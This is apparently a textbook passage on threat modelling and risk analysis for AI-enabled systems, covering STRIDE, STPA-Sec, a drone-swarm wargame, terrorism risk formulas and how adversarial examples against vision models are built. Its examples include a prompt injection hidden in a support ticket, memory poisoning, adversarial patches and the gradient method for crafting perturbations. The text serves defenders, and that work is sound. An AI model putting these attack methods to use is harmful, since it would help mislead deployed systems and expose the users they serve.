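Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, keeps the basic method but changes where engineers look. It treats the steps that assemble a prompt as a security boundary, because they mix text from many sources and nobody may have decided which of it to trust. It also counts users' trust and the correctness of answers as assets. Teams should write down actions that the system must never take. For the support desk, one might be showing a customer someone else's address.

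Microsoft also wants engineers to rank threats by impact alone and to use likelihood only to choose the kind of response. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions would happen 2,000 times a day in a service with two billion daily interactions. This argument is strongest for very large services. At a company that handles 200 tickets a day, such a failure would happen by accident once every 14 years or so on average, though an attacker who knew the right wording could cause it at once.

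In 2006, Hernan and colleagues, writing for Microsoft, told engineers to repeat the analysis until they were comfortable with the remaining threats, and admitted that they could not prove a system secure. The guidance therefore exaggerates the contrast when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes engineers can remove risks completely, whereas AI threat modelling accepts that some will remain.

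In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) recommend that teams start from the AI assets, which include training data, the model, prompts, outputs and any documents the model consults. Test results are also assets, since they show an attacker where the model performs badly. For each vulnerability, ordinary or AI-specific, the team records which of these assets it could affect and how. When a new attack appears, the team checks what the attack requires against that record. Many teams instead take a known attack from a catalogue, such as MITRE's ATLAS, and ask how someone could carry it out on their product. The researchers object to this approach because the team must examine the product again for every new attack.

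If the support desk's assistant consults the company's help pages, an ordinary flaw that lets outsiders edit those pages also lets them influence the assistant's answers. The team would record this effect, even though the flaw might have seemed only a nuisance before the assistant was added. If the company buys the model from a supplier and cannot inspect its training, the team writes down its assumptions about the model and justifies them.

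How much of this a company needs depends on its role. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between organisations that train their own model, those that run someone else's, and those that call one over the internet. The support desk runs someone else's model, so it has no training process of its own to map. If it called a supplier's model over the internet, the table would need another channel.

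### Old threats in new places, or new kinds of threat

Engineers disagree about whether STRIDE's categories still suffice, but there is a good case that they do. Under elevation of privilege, Kohnfelder and Garg already listed running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process, and servers that perform privileged operations for people not entitled to them. The poisoned ticket closely resembles the first and is an example of the second. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy reports that clients who work through catalogues of AI threats keep arriving at things they already knew from STRIDE, and lose patience. Dandy works for Shostack + Associates, which sells threat-modelling expertise and promotes a rival technique, and bases this claim on experience with clients rather than a controlled comparison.

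*ASTRIDE* (2025), by contrast, argues that STRIDE is poorly equipped for agents and adds AI-specific threats to it. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps STRIDE's six category names but changes what they cover, so that tampering extends to contaminated training data and elevation of privilege takes the form of jailbreaking. It also has engineers mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds more boundary crossings to mark, such as the one between an agent's memory and a new session.

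Some of these translations are strained. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot may gain only an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold, and no new permission on any computer. Someone who puts misleading text on their own website, where a developer later collects it for training, has changed only what they were entitled to change. STRIDE also doesn't cover users who rely on a wrong answer when nobody has attacked anything, a failure that Microsoft wants threat models to include.

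An attack on an AI component can fall into the same category as an attack on conventional software but need a different remedy. Howard and colleagues analysed a Windows flaw that let a web page run an attacker's code by embedding an object longer than 512 bytes. The programmer had forgotten to check the length, and adding the check fixed the flaw. No comparable check separates a customer's honest request from an attacker's instruction to the assistant, because both are ordinary sentences and the assistant has to act on some of them. An engineer who correctly files the poisoned ticket under elevation of privilege may still choose a remedy that does not work.

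*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) offers a compromise by adding to STRIDE a short list of threat-modeling prompts for the language-model parts of a system. One prompt concerns treating the model like a person. Shostack + Associates argue that a model does not really distinguish users from attackers, and that "don't do X" instructions tend to backfire. That may be too sweeping for current models, but the practical warning is sound, because a line in the assistant's instructions forbidding it to reveal addresses does not work like a permission check in the database. Another prompt concerns the model's explanations. If the assistant leaks an address and a worker asks it why, the answer may be plausible but unrelated to the cause.

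A team that asked the six STRIDE questions at the point where tickets reach the assistant would probably find the attack, provided somebody on the team knew that a model can follow instructions in the text it reads. A short supplement teaches them this with little effort, and for a company that only runs or calls a model, it is probably a better use of time than a new classification. A developer that trains its own model has more to protect and needs something closer to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' full list of assets.

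## Working backwards from losses and designing for breach

The support desk's engineers went through their diagram piece by piece and asked what an attacker could do at each point. They could also have started by listing the losses the company could not accept and working back to how each could happen. They would then have considered attackers late in the analysis, as one possible cause of loss among several.

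### Preventing losses and limiting them

In *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, Ross and colleagues set two objectives for controlling loss. The first is to prevent the loss altogether. If the company wants to keep its customers' addresses private, it could block malicious tickets before the assistant reads them. It could also remove the assistant's access to other customers' records, or give it a code in place of each address, so that an attacker who tricked the assistant would get nothing of value.

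The second objective, limitation, covers losses that happen anyway. Designers can limit how far a loss spreads, how long it lasts, how much of the system's function it disables and how much data it affects. A cap of one customer record per ticket limits the amount of data, and an off switch for the assistant limits the duration. Delay can help too. If the website waited ten minutes before sending any reply that contained an address, a worker would have time to stop it. Limiting one loss may mean accepting another, since switching off the assistant protects addresses but leaves customers waiting.

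Nobody can know every form of adversity in advance, so Ross and colleagues advise designers to concentrate more on the effect they want to control than on its cause. The company cannot foresee every wording that might trick the assistant, but it can list the routes through which an address could leak, such as replies, the staff console and database backups.

The cause of a loss matters more during recovery. Restoring a backup repairs the damage from a failed disk, but it may not be enough after an attack, because the attacker may have planted a program in the backup or still have a working password.

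### Assuming that the attacker is already inside

Cyber resiliency is a computer-dependent system's ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adversity. In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, Ross and colleagues assume that an adversary will get through the defences and stay for a long time. They cite numerous reports of intruders who went unnoticed for months or years, and warn that some victims may never find out.

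Menon and Vidalis think security law puts more emphasis on detection and safety law puts more on prevention because a breach can continue without anyone noticing, while an accident is usually visible at once.

Attackers can hide in some places that are very hard to inspect. They can alter firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system starts. If they control a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, they can add malicious code that appears nowhere in the source. They may also tamper with a chip's design before manufacture.

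NIST's four goals apply to accidents as well as attacks. The examples below are for an imaginary waterworks.

| Goal | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Stay informed and prepared for adversity | Staff practise running the pumps by hand |
| Withstand | Continue essential functions despite adversity | Water keeps flowing while an attacker controls the office computers |
| Recover | Restore functions during and after adversity | Engineers rebuild the pump controllers from copies they have checked |
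| Adapt | Change functions or their supports as technology, operations or threats change | Engineers redesign remote access before a new kind of controller arrives |

The waterworks can withstand an attack that nobody has detected. If the pump controls are on a separate network, an intruder on the office network cannot reach them, even if nobody knows the intruder is there. Reloading the office computers' software from a clean copy every night may remove an intruder who set off no alarm, but not one who has altered the firmware or the copy itself.

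Recovery is harder to get right because staff have to decide how far to trust each function and file as they restore it. An attacker can exploit their confusion to gain a new foothold. Ross and colleagues still want designers to prevent attacks where they can, but consider prevention feasible only in restricted circumstances. They also want a system's resiliency to match how critical it is, so a waterworks would need more than a support desk.

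### STPA-Sec step by step

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed a method for identifying which parts of a particular design to change, something the objectives for loss and the goals for resiliency don't specify. The method, STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security), extends STPA, a safety method that treats accidents as failures of control. Control can fail because a part breaks or because working parts issue the wrong commands to each other.

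Security, operations and subject experts do the analysis together. They first agree on a short list of losses that the owner will not accept. For the support desk, these might be disclosing a customer's personal data and being unable to answer customers.

The team then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Hazards include only things the designers can control, so "a reply contains another customer's data" is a hazard, but a criminal who wants addresses is not.

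The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. At the support desk, managers set the assistant's instructions and permissions, and workers supervise it. The assistant controls the database queries and the replies. It receives tickets and query results as feedback, while the workers see its replies and a log of its queries. Because the diagram includes people and company rules, it can show problems that a network map would miss, such as a worker who supervises the assistant but never sees the log.

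The team goes through the commands in the diagram and looks for any that could lead to a hazard, which are called unsafe control actions. There are four main kinds.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the support desk |
|---|---|
| Someone or something gives it when it causes harm | The assistant sends a reply containing another customer's address |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The assistant does not pass a report of a stolen account to a worker |
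| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The assistant queries the database before the website has confirmed who filed the ticket |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant keeps one customer's record open while answering the next |

A safe command can also fail to have its intended effect. The assistant might correctly pass an urgent ticket to a worker who never sees it because someone has flooded the queue.

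Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. STPA-Sec adds attackers to STPA at this step. The assistant might send the wrong address because two customers have the same name, or because a ticket contains a prompt injection. If the database releases only the record of the account that filed the ticket, neither cause leads to a leak. That rule would not stop a thief who had the customer's password, so the team would have to address that case separately.

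In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) use STPA to plan an AI data centre that could withstand a nation-state attacker. They list the steps the centre's work requires, remove as many steps and features as they can, and then define constraints on what remains. The resulting design has fixed, special-purpose software, no networking and few staff on site. It restricts the physical materials people can bring in, and its users must accept delays and intermittent service.

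Comer and Young think the usual approach of adding security controls to a general-purpose facility has limited potential. A data centre without a network needs no firewall, so there is no firewall to misconfigure. Ross and colleagues similarly find that protection built into a system's structure generally gives more confidence than protective devices do. However, removing the network greatly limits a data centre's uses. It could hardly run a public chatbot, though it might suit work whose users can wait for results.

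Comer and Young list speed among the benefits of agreeing on strategy first, saying the work took two days instead of two months. They also acknowledge that the analysis needed subject experts and that departing so far from the standard STPA process requires a facilitator. Young helped invent STPA-Sec, and the account describes planning rather than an attempt to break into a finished centre. It is therefore evidence that the method can produce a design, but not that the design is secure.

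### A wargame with a drone swarm

A wargame at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set attackers against a design, though only on paper. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a military base under a single human operator. The operator tells an AI agent the mission, and the agent sends commands to the drones through a server that gives it access to tools. A flight control system steers each drone, and a computer vision model picks out people and objects in the sensor data.

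The Blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences, with a preference for defences that would work in many scenarios. The Red team used a modified version to plan attacks. Red chose which losses it wanted to cause, but had incomplete knowledge of Blue's design. It therefore worked out what any such swarm would have to do:

- decide on a mission plan
- avoid obstacles and other aircraft
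- turn the plan into actions
- keep each drone stable and on its route
- recognise and remember anything worth reporting

Blue's system turned out to have all five functions. Red looked for unsafe control actions in them, favoured attacks that would work on many possible designs, and listed the scouting it would need to do first.

Both teams identified the same four losses, although Blue put death and injury first and Red put sensitive information first. They also found most of the same hazards, such as drones flying too close to other aircraft, but Blue missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable, which Red found. Walsh and colleagues expected the lists to be similar because hazards do not depend on how engineers build the system.

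Three of the attacks had the same aim, which was to stop a drone from raising an alert when an unidentified person was present.

In the first, Red disguised its soldiers as friendly forces, for whom the system must not raise alerts. Blue had planned to identify friendly forces by AprilTags, printed square patterns that a camera can read, and the attack failed. This verdict may be too generous to Blue, because AprilTags are a public design and contain no secret, so an intruder who photographed one might be able to print a copy.

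In the second, Red's soldiers wore adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to make a vision model miss or misidentify objects. Blue had considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken the patches' effect. Nobody could tell from the discussion whether either defense would work, and Walsh and colleagues concluded that a practical test was needed.

The third attack used decoys. When a drone detects something ambiguous, it automatically leaves its planned route to investigate. Red created ambiguous signals to draw the drone away from the real intruders. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded. This attack works without any mistake by the vision model, because the signal really is ambiguous and the drone responds as designed.

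Red proposed 21 attacks. Of these, 20 were relevant to Blue's system, 11 were unanticipated by Blue, and 10 succeeded at least partly. An attack can succeed even if the defenders anticipated it, so the last two figures measure different things.

Many of the attacks did not target an AI model. Red proposed stretching wires less than a millimetre thick across the drones' path, jamming their radio signals, draining their batteries and using mirrors to confuse their laser sensors. Other attacks involved AI, such as filling a language model's memory with false alarms or placing a prompt injection where a drone would see it. Walsh and colleagues credit STPA-Sec with this breadth, in contrast to red teaming that attacks only the model.

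They also conclude that STPA-Sec enables Blue teams to anticipate attacks. The evidence for this is weak. Blue anticipated 10 of the 21, but no second Blue team used STRIDE or attack trees for comparison, so we can't tell whether 10 is a good result. The evidence also comes from a single tabletop exercise, in which the participants mostly judged the outcomes rather than testing them. Some of the successes might fail in the field, where a thin wire has to be in exactly the right place. On the other hand, Blue may have had an easier task than real defenders, because its opponents reasoned with much the same method. An attacker who thought differently, or who had stolen design documents, might have surprised Blue more often.

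The exercise is more convincing as a way to find gaps. Before anyone had to fly a drone, it gave Blue a missed hazard to add, an undefended weakness to fix and a defence to test.

### Whether accidents and attacks share the same flaws

Walsh and colleagues give a strong version of the principle behind STPA-Sec, that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent. If they are right, one analysis and one set of repairs could serve both safety and security.

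Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, illustrates this view. It changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. A faulty sensor could also have led a controller to speed up centrifuges already spinning too fast. A mechanical limiter, which no software can override, would prevent excessive speed in either case.

The decoy attack fits too. A deer at the edge of the base could draw a drone away from its route just as Red's decoy did, and an intruder might happen to arrive at that moment. Nobody watches the route while the drone investigates, and Blue could have found that flaw by considering how the drone would respond to wildlife.

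The objection is that attackers cause such coincidences deliberately. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts programs that must survive random errors with programs that face an adversary trying to make them fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". He calls writing the second kind "programming Satan's computer", a phrase he takes from Anderson and Roger Needham.

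Suppose Blue fixes the decoy problem by having each drone cover for its neighbour. If false signals draw each drone away for 15 minutes a day, at random and independently, two neighbours will both be away for only about nine seconds a day on average:

(15 ÷ 1,440) × (15 ÷ 1,440) × 86,400 seconds ≈ 9.4 seconds.

A designer concerned only with accidents might stop there, but Red proposed triggering investigations by two drones at once, which an attacker could do just as the intruders reached the fence. Red also proposed waiting until conditions had degraded the drones' sensors. Ross and colleagues similarly warn that persistent attackers can exploit human errors, as well as stresses on a system such as unusual demands after a natural disaster.

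STPA-Sec partly answers this objection. A hazard is by definition a state that leads to a loss in the worst outside conditions, so an analyst should not dismiss the two-drone case because it is rare. *The Notion of Security Risk* goes further and treats probability as the wrong concept for judging the risk from a software vulnerability. The objection therefore applies less to the search for flaws than to the choice of repairs. Even when the same flaw could lead to an accident or an attack, a repair that is good enough for the accident may not be good enough for the attack.

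The adversarial patch shows that the way engineers describe a flaw affects how they repair it. If they describe the flaw as the vision model sometimes missing people, they may add more photographs of people in fog and shadow, which might make ordinary misses rarer but do little against a pattern designed to fool the model. A second kind of sensor at the fence would help against both ordinary misses and the patch, and engineers are more likely to add one if they describe the flaw as the alert depending entirely on one vision model. This broader description leads to a better repair and makes the claim of shared flaws more plausible.

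STPA-Sec gives engineers limited help in thinking of attacks. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports several limitations found when applying the method to a hybrid vehicle's battery management system, and proposes changes to better identify high-level attack scenarios. Some analysts now use prompts such as "tampered feedback" or "deliberate congestion of the feedback path" at the last step. These prompts help a team look in the right places, but, as with STRIDE, someone still has to know what an attacker could do there.

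STPA-Sec is particularly weak on theft of information, because a thief can copy a file without issuing a wrong command or disturbing anything the system controls. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the original method for focusing less on confidentiality, and proposes a version that follows the movement of data. At the support desk, where the worst loss is probably the disclosure of addresses, the engineers would benefit from using their data flow diagram alongside the control structure.

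## Estimating risk when the attacker reacts to the defence

Threat models and STPA-Sec usually reveal more weaknesses than the owner can afford to fix. Many organisations decide where to spend by estimating the risk to each target and protecting the ones at highest risk. This works well against earthquakes, because where they strike does not depend on which buildings engineers have reinforced. An attacker, however, may look for the targets left unprotected, so money spent on one target can raise the risk to another.

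### The formula and why agencies use it

The usual estimate is

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat is the probability that someone attacks the target in a given period, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. If a warehouse has a 10% chance of a break-in attempt each year, an attempt has a 50% chance of success, and a successful one costs $200,000, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $10,000 a year.

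*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) examines several methods built on this formula for deciding which US infrastructure to protect first, including one that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used. The formula is useful because intelligence analysts can estimate the threat, engineers the vulnerability and emergency planners the consequence, and the product lets a department compare the risk to a port with the risk to a power station. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell argues more generally for putting numbers on risk, because assessments in words often mix facts with the assessor's preferences and give no rational way to compare risks.

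For its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, DHS drew on probabilistic risk assessment, a method that originated in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. Experts supplied the probability of each choice at 18 successive stages, including the choices that terrorists would make. A National Research Council committee reviewed the work at the department's request. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008) reports that the committee criticised it for failing to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries and for being unnecessarily complex.

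### Why separate estimates can mislead

The formula is correct when read strictly. The expected loss from an attack equals the probability of the attack, times the probability of success given that attack, times the average loss given that success. Problems arise when analysts estimate the three numbers separately.

Suppose the warehouse's 50% came from a tester who tried to break in on random nights. Guards are on duty half the time, and a break-in succeeds 10% of the time when they are there and 90% of the time when they are not. Burglars who can see the guards come only on the other nights, so 90% of their attempts succeed. The real risk is $18,000 a year, not $10,000. In general,

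average of (T × V) = average T × average V + covariance of T and V,

and the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, is positive when attackers choose the weak moments. The error can also reverse a ranking. A second warehouse with the same threat and contents, and a constant vulnerability of 70%, would look riskier than the first although it is safer.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that an attacker who waits for a 90% chance of success will succeed more often than one who settles for 50%. Any estimate of a target's vulnerability therefore depends on an assumption about how the attacker decides when to strike.

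### Two targets and one budget

Which target the attacker chooses matters even more than when they attack. In a made-up example, target A is worth 100, target B is worth 60, and an attack on either has a 0.5 probability of success. In the past, 90% of attacks went to A and 10% to B. The owner can either spend the whole budget on A, which cuts the probability of success there to 0.1 and leaves B at 0.5, or split it, which cuts the probability to 0.25 for A and 0.4 for B.

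If the next attack follows the old pattern, the expected losses are:

- everything on A: 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 12
- split: 0.9 × 0.25 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 60 = 24.9

The first plan looks twice as good only if attacks keep following the old pattern. That pattern formed when an attack on A would destroy 50 on average and an attack on B would destroy 30. Once the owner has strengthened A, an attacker who wants to do the most damage will go to B.

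| Plan | Expected loss from an attack on A | Expected loss from an attack on B | Loss if 90% of attacks go to A | Loss if the attacker picks the best target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No new defence | 50 | 30 | 48 | 50 |
| Everything on A | 10 | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Split | 25 | 24 | 24.9 | 25 |

Splitting the budget between A and B leads to a loss of about 25 whatever the attacker does. Spending it all on A leads to a loss of 10 if the attacker stays with A and 30 if the attacker moves to B, so it is the better plan unless the chance of a move is above 70 to 75%. The owner only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, not estimate it precisely. Records of past attacks are little help with this, because those attackers faced a different defence. Testers of AI defences use adaptive attacks because they face the same problem.

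### Attackers who know something the defender does not

An estimate of what an attacker will do can also change what the attacker does. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns of the ranking. The attacker skips the top two because the defender may be ready for them, skips the bottom two because they may be too hard, and carries out the third. A different attacker might trust the experts and try whatever they consider most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even one produced by a random number generator.

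Keeping the assessment secret prevents this, but the attacker may still have better information. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. Based on those probabilities, the attacker should choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B will work, and switch to A if it won't.

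The expected deaths depend on how much the attacker can discover:

| What the attacker can find out in advance | Concentrate on B | Protect against both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The second row is Brown and Cox's main case, and the other rows follow from the same figures. In the third row, the attacker prefers A if both plans will work.

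An attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker can check both plans in advance. The chance of a successful attack is then 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker knows nothing, because the attacker avoids choosing a plan that will fail. Brown and Cox suggest that the defender faces the lowest risk in this case, because the attacker gives up if neither plan will work, which happens 28% of the time, but this lowers only the number of attacks.

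Even a large record of past attacks can point the wrong way. Brown and Cox invented one in which the attackers are a mixture of elite and ordinary teams:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for either kind of team. A looks easier in the bottom row only because the elite teams nearly always chose it. A defender who saw only that row would strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushed attackers towards B, each kind of team would succeed about twice as often as before. The example doesn't explain why elite teams preferred the attack that failed more often. Perhaps A was cheaper or offered a bigger reward, and a defender would want to know which before spending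 anything.

### Working out the attacker's best response

In the formula, the probability of each attack is something experts supply. A defender-attacker-defender model calculates the attacker's choice instead. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then responds with whatever the investment has made available. Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, write the problem as

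min over defences, max over attacks, min over responses, of expected damage.

The inputs are the cost of each defence, the damage from every combination of defence and attack, and how much each response would reduce that damage. The outputs are the best plan for a given budget, the attacks that remain most dangerous under that plan, and a curve showing how the damage falls as the budget grows. Intelligence agencies can use this list of attacks to decide which attack preparations to watch for.

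In a small example by Brown and colleagues, the best defence for a budget of 3 leaves damage of 6, 8 and 7 from three possible attacks. That defence also allows two responses. One takes 1 off the damage from each of the second and third attacks, and the other takes 2 off the damage from the second only. In the model, the defender must divide effort between the responses without knowing exactly which attack has happened. Splitting the effort equally reduces the damage from the second attack to 8 − 0.5 − 1 = 6.5 and from the third to 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. Any other split would leave one of these two figures higher.

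These models can handle large systems. By 2008, according to Brown and colleagues, students and staff of the Naval Postgraduate School had done more than a hundred studies of infrastructure. Brown and colleagues also described a program that runs on a laptop and looks for the weak points of an electricity grid, measuring damage as the demand for power that goes unmet during repairs. This is an advantage over scoring one target at a time because, as Brown and Cox point out, losing a substation matters mainly if it leads to a blackout.

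Parnell, Smith and Moxley of the US Military Academy compared a model of this kind with conventional risk assessment. According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), they found that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may understate them. They still used conventional methods to estimate adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of attacks. A response model needs those estimates too. In the two-target case, for example, somebody has to establish that the money would cut A's success probability to 0.1.

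The simplest versions also assume that the attacker sees the defence and wants whatever would hurt the defender most, but a thief may care little about the target whose loss the owner fears. In the two-target case, an attacker moves from the strengthened A to B only if 0.5 times B's value to the attacker exceeds 0.1 times A's value. An attacker who values B at less than a fifth of A will stay with A, and the split then wastes money.

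### Simulating many possible attackers

Adversarial risk analysis allows for doubt about what the attacker wants. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe it as a way for analysts to express their beliefs about an opponent's aims, capabilities, probability estimates and style of strategic reasoning. The version in Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, has four steps when the attacker can see the defence:

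1. Draw one possible attacker at random from the defender's beliefs, with particular aims and particular estimates of what will succeed.
2. Work out that attacker's best choice against a given defence.
3. Repeat thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose an attack is its estimated probability.
4. Do this for each defence, and choose the one with the best expected result for the defender.

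Suppose the owner of A and B thinks that B is worth between nothing and as much as A to the attacker, with every ratio equally likely. If the owner spends all the money on A, the attacker has an 80% chance of moving to B, and the expected loss is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26. The split is slightly better, with an expected loss of 24.6. If the owner instead believes that B is worth at most half as much as A to the attacker, the chance of a move drops to 60%. The expected loss is then 22 if all the money goes to A and 25 with the split.

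Rios and Rios Insua apply the method to undercover air marshals, in a version where neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. They use invented figures, in which marshals cut a hijacker's chance of success from 80% to 10%, at some cost. The defender considers two classes of attacker and knows less about the second. In 10,000 simulations of each, 84% of the first class and 39% of the second tried to hijack a plane, which gave an overall probability of an attempt of 75%. On the defender's scale from 0 to 100, using marshals scored 74.0 and doing without them scored 45.9. Marshals would remain the better choice at any probability of an attempt above about 31%, so even a large overestimate would not change the decision.

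The attacker also has to guess what the defender will do, the defender may have to guess at that guess, and so on. Standard game theory stops this regress by assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least the odds of each possibility. Rios and Rios Insua think this is unrealistic for enemies who hide things from each other. They model only as many levels of guessing as the defender's information allows, then use a distribution that favours no particular answer.

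A detailed model of the attacker can be dangerous if it is wrong. In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, a defender has split guards equally between two sites. The share of guards at a site is the probability that an attack there fails. The defender believes that the attacker overestimates the number at Site 1. Under the analysis, the defender should move 15% of all the guards from Site 1 to Site 2, leaving 35% at Site 1 and 65% at Site 2, and there is a 94% probability that the attacker will choose Site 2. If those beliefs are right, an attack succeeds about 37% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who knew the real numbers would go to Site 1 and succeed 65% of the time.

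### The defence of conventional methods

Ezell and colleagues (2010), whose article Brown and Cox answered, defended using conventional risk assessment for terrorism. They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and said that every probability depends on the assessor's current knowledge, whether it concerns a terrorist or a reactor. In a later letter, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems.

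This defence is partly right, because analysts can use the formula without assuming last year's pattern of attacks. If they estimate that every attack would go to B once the owner had strengthened A, the formula gives a loss of 30 and favours the split. The static calculation went wrong because it kept the old threat estimate.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that analysts cannot take account of facts that only the attacker knows. They add that one small counterexample can refute a general claim, and cite evidence that experts predict political conflict badly. Ezell had pointed to a US military project for forecasting crises, with targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. An evaluation found that naive models could come close to those targets by relying largely on past events, though a model that only projects the past forward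 misses every start and end of a conflict.

The counterexamples prove that the formula can mislead, but not how often. Brown and Cox complain that nobody has shown that it works better than chance, yet they offer no record of successful predictions for their preferred methods either. Adversarial risk analysis still relies on experts to judge what attackers want and believe. That is probably easier than judging what attackers will do next, although they may hide their aims as carefully as their plans. The method also lets experts see where they disagree.

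### Choosing a plan when little is known about the attacker

Each approach needs different knowledge and goes wrong in a different way.

| Approach | What the defender needs to know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence | How likely each attack is once the new defence is in place | The estimate reflects attackers' behaviour under the old defence |
| Defender-attacker-defender model | Which attacks are feasible and how much damage each would do | The defender pays to stop attacks that nobody wants to make |
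| Adversarial risk analysis | The range of aims, beliefs and ways of deciding that attackers may have | The defender relies on a detailed but wrong picture |

When the defender does not know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit the known facts and chooses the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In their example, this means protecting against both attack plans, which lowers the worst-case expected deaths from 342,000 to 144,000. However, if the attacker can discover nothing useful, this choice raises expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000.

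The result also depends on which attacks are on the list. If the defender includes an attacker who can do anything, the most extreme attack will determine how the whole budget is spent, so the defender first needs a limit such as a capability tier or a design basis threat. A red team can help add to the list. The National Academies report on the DHS assessment notes that a team trying to win for the adversary helps show how the defender could respond to each course of action.

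For adversarial risk analysis, Rios and Rios Insua advise checking whether changing one of the defender's guesses would change the recommendation. If it would, the defender should collect more intelligence before acting; otherwise, better information about that guess would not help. Brown and Cox give an example where research would revise plan B's 60% chance of success to either 40% or 80%, and plan A's 30% to either 25% or 35%. Plan B remains the attacker's better choice in every case, so the defender gains nothing by learning the result. The owner of targets A and B would likewise gain nothing from a more exact count of past attacks, but it would be worth paying to learn whether attackers can see that A is better protected and whether they want B at all.

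## Manipulating an AI component through its inputs

An attacker who wants to misuse ordinary software usually has to find a programming mistake or steal a password. With an AI component, an attacker may also be able to change its behaviour through an input of the kind it normally accepts, such as a photograph or an email. Attackers usually use adversarial examples against image classifiers and prompt injection against language models.

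### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. An attacker can leave the weights alone and adjust the input to increase the loss. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that gives

max over δ of loss(model(x + δ), y), where no colour value in δ exceeds ε in size.

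The limit ε keeps the change small enough for a person to overlook. Researchers often set it at 8/255, which lets each colour value (from 0 to 255) change by at most 8.

Tiny changes to an input can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of an image's 150,000 colour values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. If camera noise moves each value up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the movements cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 0.04. An attacker who knows the weights can move each value by the same 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, which then falls by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, almost 400 times the typical shift from noise.

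Real vision models are more complicated than this sum, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate which way to move each input value to increase the loss. The attacker moves each value slightly in that direction and repeats the process, cutting back any change that goes over the limit.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, found that images altered to fool one model often fooled others too, including models trained on different data. Few attackers have the weights of a commercial model, but they can attack a substitute model and try the resulting images on the real target. The images often work on both because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns, including some that people don't notice.

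### Patches and current vision systems

An attacker who cannot edit the pixels in a car's camera can still put a sticker on a road sign. The sticker covers only a small area and can have any pattern, however conspicuous, but it has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. The attacker therefore simulates many views and looks for the pattern that gives the model the highest average loss across them.

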